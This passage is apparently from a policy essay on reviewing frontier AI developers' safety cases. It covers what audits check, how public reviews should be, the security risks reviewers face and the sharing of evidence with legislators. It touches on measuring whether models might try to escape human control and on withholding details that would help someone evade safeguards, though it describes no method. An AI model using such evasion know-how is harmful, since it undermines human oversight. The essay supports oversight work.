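These rules are easy to misread because "audit" can mean several kinds of work. A duty to be audited usually covers only compliance with a written standard, so a company can meet it without anyone judging its safety argument. For example, an auditor could give DeepMind a favourable report without considering whether severe harm really requires stealth.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives a reason to doubt that audits alone can work yet. She thinks outsiders can usefully evaluate safety cases and check compliance, but the science of losing control of AI is still young. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor can clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If an auditor correctly applies a poor standard, the public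 gets an accurate result that doesn't tell it what it needs to know.

A law that required review of the argument would have to specify which deployments need a review, who may do it, what standard applies and which official receives the full report. It should also protect the reviewers' right to tell the public that evidence is missing. Otherwise the developer could meet its legal duty while publishing only the sentence "independent experts have reviewed our safety case".

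### How much should be public?

Barrett and colleagues could write their review only because DeepMind had published its safety case, and they think such disclosure should become standard. They see substantial value in some form of open review, even if some evidence stays secret, because it allows wider scrutiny and helps the field develop better norms. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if they must rely on opaque judgement. Her argument is strong while experts still disagree about the basics, because other reviewers can't learn much from a secret review.

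The security argument is strongest for details that would help someone steal a model or evade a safeguard. Reviewers can be targets too. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a large amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses (*Update on Security at METR*, 2026).

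METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. A review team could use similar levels and keep the most dangerous details in a separate annex, so that a board member can read the argument without also receiving instructions for defeating a safeguard.

These risks justify cutting particular details, but rarely justify publishing only the verdict. Attackers learn very little from "nine of the eleven tests are nearly the same", and the developer's possible embarrassment isn't a security reason to cut it.

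Some evidence should go to officials even if it can't go to the public. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to see METR's full report. Legislators could then examine the redacted evidence without publishing it. They would need technical staff to interpret it, and each new recipient could leak it.

The remaining worry is that criticism will make developers publish less. DeepMind received a long list of faults after publishing its safety case, and a rival that published nothing avoided such criticism. Barrett and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by keeping their criticism constructive and grounding it in evidence. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, METR sees a related danger in disclosure rules, because developers who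 have to reveal the risks they discover have a reason not to look for them.

Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence against the worry that reviewers who publish criticism will lose access. In May 2026, METR published its judgement that part of a risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. But this is only one company, and it was under pressure after several security incidents, so it might have given less access otherwise.

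A duty on all developers to publish would help more than politeness, because a developer couldn't avoid criticism by staying silent. It could still publish something too vague to criticise, so the duty would have to cover the structure of the argument, the main evidence and the known doubts. A duty to run certain tests would also make it harder to avoid bad news by not looking. Until such rules exist, reviewers can at least give credit for disclosure. If a developer admits a weakness in its own safety case, the report should say that the developer found it first.
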